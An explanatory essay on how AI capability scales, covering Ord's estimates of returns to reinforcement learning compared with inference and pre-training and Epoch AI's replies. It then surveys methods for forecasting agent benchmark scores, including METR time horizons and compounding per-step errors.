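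The inference slope has wider support. Ord found about the same slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a different AIME test and for several OpenAI models on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but he notes that other combinations of model and test level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

### The conversion to pre-training

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the one before. Ord's educated guess is that a similar improvement from reinforcement learning would take a millionfold increase in its compute. None of his charts compares reinforcement learning directly with pre-training, so he compared each with inference. He used an estimate from two earlier studies that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same improvement, so a thousandfold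 (10³) increase in inference corresponds to a millionfold (10⁶) increase in reinforcement learning.

| Link in the chain | Ord's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times more inference | AIME accuracy rises from 20% to 80% | Measured for o1, with similar slopes for some other models |
| 100 times more reinforcement learning | AIME accuracy rises from 33% to 66% | Measured for o1 |
| Reinforcement learning that matches 100 times more inference | 10,000 times | Extrapolated from o1, supported by the combined chart for o1 and o3 |
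| Inference that matches 100 times more pre-training | 1,000 times | Borrowed from studies of other methods |
| Reinforcement learning that matches 100 times more pre-training | 1,000,000 times | Guess that combines the two conversions |

The two earlier studies are also consistent with figures much lower than Ord's 1,000. Jones found that 10 times more training replaced about 15 times more search in Hex. At that rate, 100 times more training would replace about 225 times more search. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated that 100 times more training could be exchanged for 100 to 1,000 times more inference, so Ord's figure is at the top of their range. They examined techniques such as tree search and drawing many answers to keep the best. Their summary gives no exchange rate for chain of thought, the technique closest to what o1 does.

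Ord had earlier given a looser estimate from the same studies in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, where he wrote that ten times more inference is often worth roughly 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute. MIRI's newer *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or about 14 times as many, to reach the same score on GPQA Diamond.

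The next table puts each of these rates through Ord's second step. It assumes that they hold over two factors of ten.

| Evidence for the first step | Inference that matches 100 times more pre-training | Reinforcement learning that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | 225 times | 51,000 times |
| 2023 survey of techniques | 100 to 1,000 times | 10,000 to 1,000,000 times |
| GPQA Diamond, counted in tokens | about 210 times | 43,000 times |
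| Ord's earlier reading | 100 to 10,000 times | 10,000 to 100,000,000 times |

The second step squares any error in the first, so the millionfold figure could be far too high or too low. It is still consistent with the other evidence that *equal gains* fails, because even the lowest figure in the table is 100 times the pre-training increase it matches.

A commenter on the essay expected a smaller gap in the long run. At first, adding compute to reinforcement learning was much cheaper for developers than adding new training problems. As compute becomes the larger expense, developers should add both, which should improve the returns. The commenter guessed that reinforcement learning would then need 1.5 to 2 times as many factors of ten as pre-training, rather than 3 times as many, so a hundredfold increase in pre-training would correspond to 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

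### What longer reasoning contributes

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers at a given length and can also teach the model to make good use of much longer reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate these effects by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from.

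Sonnet 3.7's accuracy is roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes. Ord used this relationship to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would score if it wrote only as much as the older model. He attributes the improvement over the older model at equal length to reinforcement learning, and the rest to longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
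|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The 28-point gain on MATH required about 30 times as many tokens. Training is a one-time expense, but a company that deploys the model pays for those tokens every time the model answers.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* used the same pair of models and found a roughly even split between training and longer reasoning. It counted the entire difference between the older model and Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking switched off as a gain from training. But even in that mode, Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older model, and Ord's method counts the benefit of those tokens as longer reasoning. Epoch AI also measured the gains in equivalent pre-training compute, not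 percentage points, so the two splits would differ somewhat anyway.

Neither split shows what the older model could have achieved with more tokens alone. Ord says that reinforcement learning taught the newer model to use the longer reasoning productively. His percentages measure how much of the gain a company has to keep paying for.

Another commenter made a similar objection using xAI's Grok 4, which had probably received at least 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning as a version fresh from pre-training. Taken literally, Ord's ratio implies that the earlier version could match Grok 4 with 100 times more inference, and the commenter asked whether Ord would really predict that. Ord replied that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from making extra inference useful, so the two are not alternatives.

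The exchange rate can therefore apply only to problems that a model can already solve by reasoning for longer. Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for such problems, but adds that reinforcement learning also lets models solve tasks that no amount of inference could have solved before.

### One company's curve at one date

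Epoch AI also considers the evidence for Ord's ratio thin. It comes from a few points on one company's charts, and outsiders don't know the details of the training. Ord argues that other leading companies can't be getting much better returns, because their models are about as good as OpenAI's. Similar quality is weak evidence for this, because two companies could reach it with very different amounts of reinforcement learning.

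The slope depends heavily on the training recipe. Epoch AI points to an experiment in which a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although the experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3 did. If a better recipe doubled the reinforcement learning slope in Ord's chart, his factor of 10,000 would fall to 100 and his factor of a million to 1,000. Epoch AI thinks such progress is likely. When OpenAI trained o1 and o3, reinforcement learning took so little of the training budget that the company had little reason to make it efficient. Since then, developers have probably improved both their algorithms and their training tasks.

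Epoch AI's other reply is that the recurring cost of long reasoning is falling. It estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, as chips get cheaper, smaller models catch up and models learn to reason more concisely. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million and cost about a third as much in total, even though each token cost more.

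At these rates, a thirtyfold increase in inference cost would disappear in one and a half to two years. That helps customers who can wait, but those who want the newest capability would still pay the high initial price. Epoch AI warns that costs may not keep falling so fast. Part of the decline may come from distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's output and tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

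### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

A method with poor returns can still produce large gains at low cost if little has been spent on it so far. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. OpenAI has said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, almost certainly referring to reinforcement learning, but it has not said how much either model used.

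The first three rows of the next table are Epoch AI's estimates from May 2025. The last comes from a chart without numbers that xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025.

| Model | Reinforcement learning in FLOPs | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10^20 | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10^23 | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 | about 20% |
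| Grok 4 (xAI) | not disclosed | about 100% |

The low figures for the Microsoft and Nvidia models are somewhat misleading. Before reinforcement learning, the Microsoft model trained on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's o3-mini, and the Nvidia model trained on examples generated by DeepSeek-R1. Both therefore benefited from the reinforcement learning of those earlier models, which estimates of their own compute leave out.

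A developer's starting share determines what further scaling costs, as the next table shows.

| Reinforcement learning at the start, compared with pre-training | Total training compute after 10 times more reinforcement learning | After 100 times more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 times the original total | 2 times |
| 20% | 2.5 times | 17.5 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times | 50.5 times |

When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a developer can increase it tenfold for about 9% more total training compute. By Ord's ratio, this brings the same improvement as tripling the inference compute for every answer, so it is well worth doing. When reinforcement learning already uses as much compute as pre-training, the same tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

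The argument that cheap scaling must end therefore doesn't depend on the disputed millionfold figure. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion months earlier from growth rates alone. If reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

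The exchange rate does matter for future scaling. If reinforcement learning and pre-training start with equal shares of compute, a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning would require about 500,000 times the total compute. At fourfold growth a year, that would take more than nine years, while a thousandfold increase would take about four and a half. Both estimates assume that companies could sustain that growth, which is doubtful.

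In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached equal shares but were probably close. In the original essay, *How Well Does RL Scale*, he had expected a further tenfold increase to bring one more jump in reasoning ability. The revision allows for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern of hundredfold increases in training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search.

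Epoch AI uses rough, illustrative costs to explain how this was possible. Until September 2024, most language models had about 100 times as much pre-training as post-training, so GPT-4.5 might have taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new reasoning methods, $2 million of post-training could give the same performance after $20 million of pre-training.

The tenfold saving comes from Epoch AI's earlier study of reasoning models. Epoch fitted an S-curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Estimates for other models and tests ranged from 1 to 100 times, and reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks in a wider collection.

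Epoch AI also says that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. At Ord's ratio, tripling reinforcement learning compute would help only about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 1.4. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI's estimate includes the benefit of longer reasoning and covers the first models to use the new methods, whereas Ord's slope measures the gain from further increases. In the cost example, post-training stays at $2 million, so the saving comes entirely from a better method and doesn't show the returns to more reinforcement learning.

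GPT-5 isn't evidence that large-scale pre-training had stopped working either. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as its pre-training compute would suggest. But a model can match that trend and still do worse than a smaller one with better post-training. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

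Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI chose a smaller model mainly because time was short. Reinforcement learning experiments take longer and use more compute on a large model, good training tasks were scarce, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

The comparison also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. If a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training data, part of that model's compute arguably belongs in GPT-5's total. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5 despite a smaller final run, but public information doesn't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

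### Why released models can't isolate the effect

To measure the effect of reinforcement learning, developers could give copies of one of their own pre-trained models different amounts of this training and test them all with the same number of tokens. Outsiders have to compare released models, which differ in several ways at once.

The starting model is often uncertain. For example, o3 may have started from GPT-4o or the later GPT-4.1. If OpenAI gave o3 a better starting model than o1, perhaps by improving the pre-training data, then some of o3's threefold saving in tokens did not come from reinforcement learning, and Ord's estimate of the returns is too high. Similarly, he noted that any improvement in Sonnet 3.7's pre-training would make the direct contribution of reinforcement learning even smaller than he calculated.

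Distillation can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. DeepSeek built R1 from its V3 model, but Epoch AI points out that V3 had already learned partly from the output of an earlier version of R1. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit of reinforcement learning, so comparing the two models understates what reinforcement learning added.

Holding the number of tokens equal removes the direct effect of longer reasoning but leaves these other differences. A training curve for a single model avoids most of them, which makes OpenAI's graph for o1 some of the best public evidence. But answers often get longer during reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's published run, they grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If o1's answers also grew, part of the improvement that Ord attributes to more training came from more inference.

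## Forecasting agent benchmark scores from loss, compute and general capability

Many outsiders want to know how good next year's agents will be, but they know little about how companies train their leading models. Forecasters usually first predict a quantity that changes smoothly, such as pre-training loss or a measure of general capability, and then convert it into a score on a particular benchmark.

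### Where the errors enter

Suppose that general capability S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C, and that the benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve in S:

S = a + b · log C

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

The first step fails if capability starts to grow faster or slower than before. The effect on the predicted score depends on where the forecast falls on the curve. If S turns out 0.4 higher than forecast, a predicted score of 50% becomes 60%, but a predicted 95% becomes 97%. The second step fails if the curve has the wrong shape or ceiling, or if a new training method raises the task score without raising S by the expected amount.

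Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured the error of the second step on its own in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. For each of 66 tasks, they fitted a logistic curve from average loss to accuracy, using the training runs of open language models. They then tested the curves on other runs and supplied the true loss at every later checkpoint, so the first step added no error. The predicted accuracies were still off by 3.56 percentage points on average. Errors were around four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on familiar models trained with a new random seed.

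The team also trained a neural network to forecast accuracy for the rest of a run from the task accuracies in the first 20% of training and the model's losses on individual tokens. Its predictions were off by 1.99 points. About 90% of the improvement over the logistic curve came from using a more flexible predictor with the early accuracies, and token losses accounted for the rest. Adding average loss to the early accuracies did not help. The network did better even though only the logistic curve had the advantage of using the true losses from later in the run.

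An error of 3.56 points is small next to an expected gain of 40 points on a benchmark, but it matters a lot when a developer has to choose between similar runs. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher accuracy on a task 76.6% of the time. The logistic curve was right 63.7% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. All 66 tasks were multiple choice, which is much simpler than acting as an agent.

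### From pre-training compute to the finished model

A forecaster can also predict a model's score after post-training directly from its pre-training compute, without using the loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 7,000 models and six benchmarks. For each level of pre-training compute, it estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. This score followed an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. At 10^24 FLOPs, it was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH.

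They then fitted the boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. This test cannot detect a boundary set far too high, which would have 100% of the models below it and miss the target by only 2 points. On a stricter measure, which also counts how far scores lie from the boundary, the S-curve's error was about 20% lower than that of a boundary ignoring compute. Both tests left out new models whose compute fell outside the earlier range, so they do not show how well the curve extrapolates to larger amounts of compute.

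The boundary for hard mathematics kept rising. According to a second fit, the best models with 13 billion parameters went from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems between the start and end of the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge. Newer models of that size probably trained on more text and therefore used more pre-training compute. But Zhang and colleagues found that models that had only been pre-trained were already near the boundary on MMLU-Pro and far below it in mathematics. Pre-training compute is therefore a poor guide to the skills that post-training improves most. Agent skills are probably among them, although none of the six benchmarks tests an agent.

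### From general capability to agent scores

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) combined models from many developers in one scaling law. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks and looked for weighted averages that captured most of the differences between models. One average, which they interpret as general capability, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three captured about 97%. General capability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute within each family, but families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability.

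For agents, the researchers used instruction-tuned models and two agent benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They set aside the best-scoring tenth of the models on each benchmark and fitted S-curves to the rest. The curves accurately predicted GPT-4's score on both benchmarks and Claude 2's on AgentBench, although these models scored more than 10 points above those used in the fit. Programming ability had a large weight in the predictions for both benchmarks.

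This is good evidence that ordinary benchmarks were informative about agent performance in models of that time. However, each test involved only one or two strong models and covered only the second step, predicting agent performance from ordinary benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues already had those scores for GPT-4, but a forecast for a future model would have to predict them too.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, added the missing step. They tried pre-training compute and release date as starting points, and two intermediate measures: general capability, calculated much as above, and a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. They tested each method on past results from 38 models and six benchmarks that did not involve agents. The table gives the typical error for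 the leading models, in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| General capability | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using an intermediate measure improved the forecast in three of four cases, but predicting from compute through Elo gave the worst forecast. The differences are uncertain because few models were at the frontier and some test periods lasted only two months.

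Pimpale and colleagues forecast agents' benchmark scores by predicting Elo from release date, then benchmark score from Elo. They used release date because most leading developers no longer disclose their training compute. They made separate forecasts for agents with a few simple tools and for agents with the best published software around them. For January 2026, they predicted that agents with simple tools would score 54% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified and that agents with the best software would score 87%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they predicted 55% and 66%, respectively. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, they predicted a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of human experts.

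One SWE-bench forecast was too low and the other too high. In September 2025, Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only a command line and a file editor, more than 20 points above the forecast for agents with simple tools. In November, it reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, about 6 points below the forecast for agents with the best software. The first comparison is inexact because Sonnet 4.5 could reason at length, while Pimpale and colleagues limited their agents to 50 messages. But they had warned that their method left out models trained to reason, which probably explains the larger error. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught models to do much of what had previously required elaborate software.

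The curve's ceiling, which Pimpale and colleagues assumed to be 100%, may explain part of the smaller miss. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, about 28% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. If no agent could pass the problems with faulty tests, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The real ceiling is less clear because OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training.

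### How small gains per step add up

An agent's score can change suddenly even if its underlying skill improves smoothly. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the agent succeeds with probability p^n. Setting this to one half gives the length at which it completes half its tasks:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

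| Accuracy per step | Steps at which half the tasks succeed | Steps at which 80% succeed | Chance of completing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | almost 0% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 95% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score on a single-step test, but it raises the success rate on a 500-step task from under 1% to 61%.

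*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. If an agent's task length at 50% success doubles every year, starting from one step, its accuracy per step must rise from 50% to 71%, then to 84%, 92% and 96%. Its score on a single-step benchmark therefore rises less each year, even though its usefulness may be growing just as quickly.

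Compute still has diminishing returns when errors compound. When errors are rare, the task length n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so if the error rate falls as a power of compute, task length rises as the same power. With the exponent of 0.178 for reducible pre-training loss, ten times the compute would make tasks only 1.5 times longer. This is only an illustration, because average loss is not the same as an agent's error rate per step. But under any such power law, task length grows exponentially over time only if compute does too, or if something else is improving.

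### When steps depend on one another

Sinha and colleagues tested how well the formula describes real models. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to every word. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right.

If that accuracy had lasted, the models could have continued for a long time. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, but all of them became less accurate as the task went on.

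The researchers suspected that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. To test this, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, but this decline almost disappeared in very large models. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, and increasing model size did not prevent this further drop.

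Reasoning before each answer did prevent it. Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason first were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for the right answer instead of continuing the existing pattern, or that the models may have ignored their earlier answers. Removing the history from models that did not reason also reduced the problem, which favours the second explanation.

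Reasoning also let models complete more steps per turn. The test measured the most additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could not do even a few when it answered directly, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, did more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the steps were independent, these last two results would correspond to per-step accuracies of 99.95% and 99.99%, a difference too small for most benchmarks to detect.

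Pre-training loss would be a poor guide to these differences, since R1 and V3 started from the same pre-training. But the task is unusually simple. A model can add a list of numbers in any order, whereas a real agent has to choose its actions. It may also be able to undo mistakes, in which case p^n would underestimate its chance of success.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of real tasks, mostly in software, by how long a skilled person takes to complete them. It fits a logistic curve to an agent's success rate against the logarithm of that time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This differs from the task horizon length in reinforcement learning.

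Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a model in which an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task. Under this model, the agent's time horizon at 80% success would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of its horizon at 50%. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% ones. After further analysis of the data, Ord dropped the constant-risk model and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk falls as a task proceeds.

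*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve cannot support this conclusion either, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's risk of failure stays constant during each task, but it fails half of the hard tasks within 10 minutes and half of the easy ones within 1,000 minutes. If the two kinds are equally common at every length, it succeeds on 75% of 10-minute tasks, 47% of 100-minute tasks and 25% of 1,000-minute tasks. The success rate drops quickly at first and then slowly because hard tasks account for nearly all the early failures, and the successes on longer tasks are mostly easy ones. A risk that fell during each task would produce a similar pattern.

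Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. If the risk is constant, the chance that two attempts at a 10-minute task both succeed equals the chance that one attempt at a 20-minute task of the same difficulty succeeds. In the example, both chances average 62%. If the risk fell during a task, two successes at 10 minutes would be less likely than one at 20.

In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which this comparison clearly indicated a falling risk. For five leading models in an earlier version of the data, it suggested a risk that rises on average, but in the newer version the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also assumes that attempts at a task are independent and that difficulty varies in the same way at every length. A forecaster therefore can't work out an agent's reliability per step from its time horizon. Even the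 80% horizon is uncertain. In an analysis by Moss that Zhao cites, allowing for differences in difficulty changed it by about a factor of ten.

The 50% horizon has still grown steadily. The 2025 paper found that it doubled every 207 days, and the 80% horizon every 204. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated 50% horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). It gave a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimates a doubling time of about four months.

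METR's current tasks can no longer reliably measure the newest agents. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. The tasks also tend to give clear feedback, but METR found in 2025 that agents struggled more in messier settings, where they had to look for information themselves or could not easily tell whether they were succeeding.

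### Why a trend over time is not a scaling law

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' results on many benchmarks into one number, much like the general capability in the two-step forecast. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 125.8, o1 at 142.3, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Epoch AI later estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. The size of a point is set by convention, and scores change slightly between editions, with o1 at 142.7 in a later table.

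Both trends are useful for short-term forecasts, but neither is evidence of a law that connects agent performance to pre-training loss. Developers change the compute, training data, algorithms, reinforcement learning and reasoning length from one model to the next, and a trend over calendar time combines the effects of all these changes.

Compute alone is unlikely to explain the trend in METR's time horizon, because the doubling time has changed. Suppose training compute grew fourfold a year throughout, as Epoch AI has estimated for recent years. A horizon that doubles every 207 days grows 3.4-fold a year, which would make it proportional to compute to the power 0.88. One that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold a year, which would make the exponent 2.05. A law in compute alone should have a constant exponent. Both values are also far above the 0.178 expected from reducible loss and independent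 steps.

The timing is consistent with reinforcement learning having sped up progress, since o1 appeared in September 2024. But inference compute and training data also changed in that period, and their effects can't be separated from those of reinforcement learning using these trends. The company charts behind Ord's exchange rates have the same limitation.

### Similar scores, different gains

A good forecast of an agent's score may not indicate how much the agent will improve if it keeps working. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that spent hours on research and engineering tasks, testing and revising their solutions. The study used 71 tasks in ten categories and tested four or five of its ten models in each category. In formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had similar scores early on, but the gap between them grew as they continued.

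To describe this, the researchers gave each model two values per category, one for its early score and one for its later growth. If q is the score as a fraction of the maximum, and τ is the time spent as a fraction of the total, then

q / (1 − q) = e^A · (τ/τ₀)^κ

Here τ₀ is the time of the first measurement, A sets the score at that time, and κ sets how fast the score grows. Suppose two agents both score 20% after 2 hours, but κ is 0.2 for one and 0.6 for the other. After 12 hours, the first would score 26% and the second 42%.

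Zheng and colleagues calculated A and κ from a model's results on 29 other benchmarks, condensed into five measures of capability. For each category, they fitted separate weights for A and κ. In software engineering, for example, benchmarks of work on large codebases tracked the final score more closely, while benchmarks of scientific reasoning tracked continued improvement. A single index of general capability would lose this distinction. These correlations come from only five models, so the particular benchmarks may not matter much.

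The fitted curves predicted later scores with a typical error of 2.31 points. Assuming that scores would not change gave an error of 3.10, and fitting a separate curve to each model gave 2.52. The improvement is modest, and the forecasts covered later hours for models whose early hours were already in the data, not new models.

Average scores also may not show which agents still benefit from more time. Between the first and last measured intervals, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9, while the share of models that improved on a typical task fell from 83% to 48%. Some agents stopped improving because they had made their gains early. On tasks about speeding up computer systems, three models had made at least 91% of their later gains when 60% of the time limit had passed, while GLM-5.2 had made 71.5%.

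Progress can also vary between kinds of task for reasons that general capability does not capture. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why progress has been much slower in computer use, where an agent operates websites and applications much as a person does, than in programming. It is often easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item or submitted a form, so one might expect reinforcement learning to work about as well in both.

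His main explanation is that agents can't practise on live websites in parallel. He also mentions that models see less high-quality visual material in pre-training and that video quickly fills the limited space for their input. He does not test how much each cause contributes. He and his colleagues found that agents learn most from additional environments, which supports his main explanation because computer use lacks environments.

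Patel expects rapid progress once coding agents can build faithful copies of popular applications. Computer-use scores could then rise sharply without a change in pre-training loss, and a forecast based on loss would predict neither the delay nor the jump. He is less confident about tasks that can't be replayed, because nobody knows whether skills learned in simulated environments will carry over to them.
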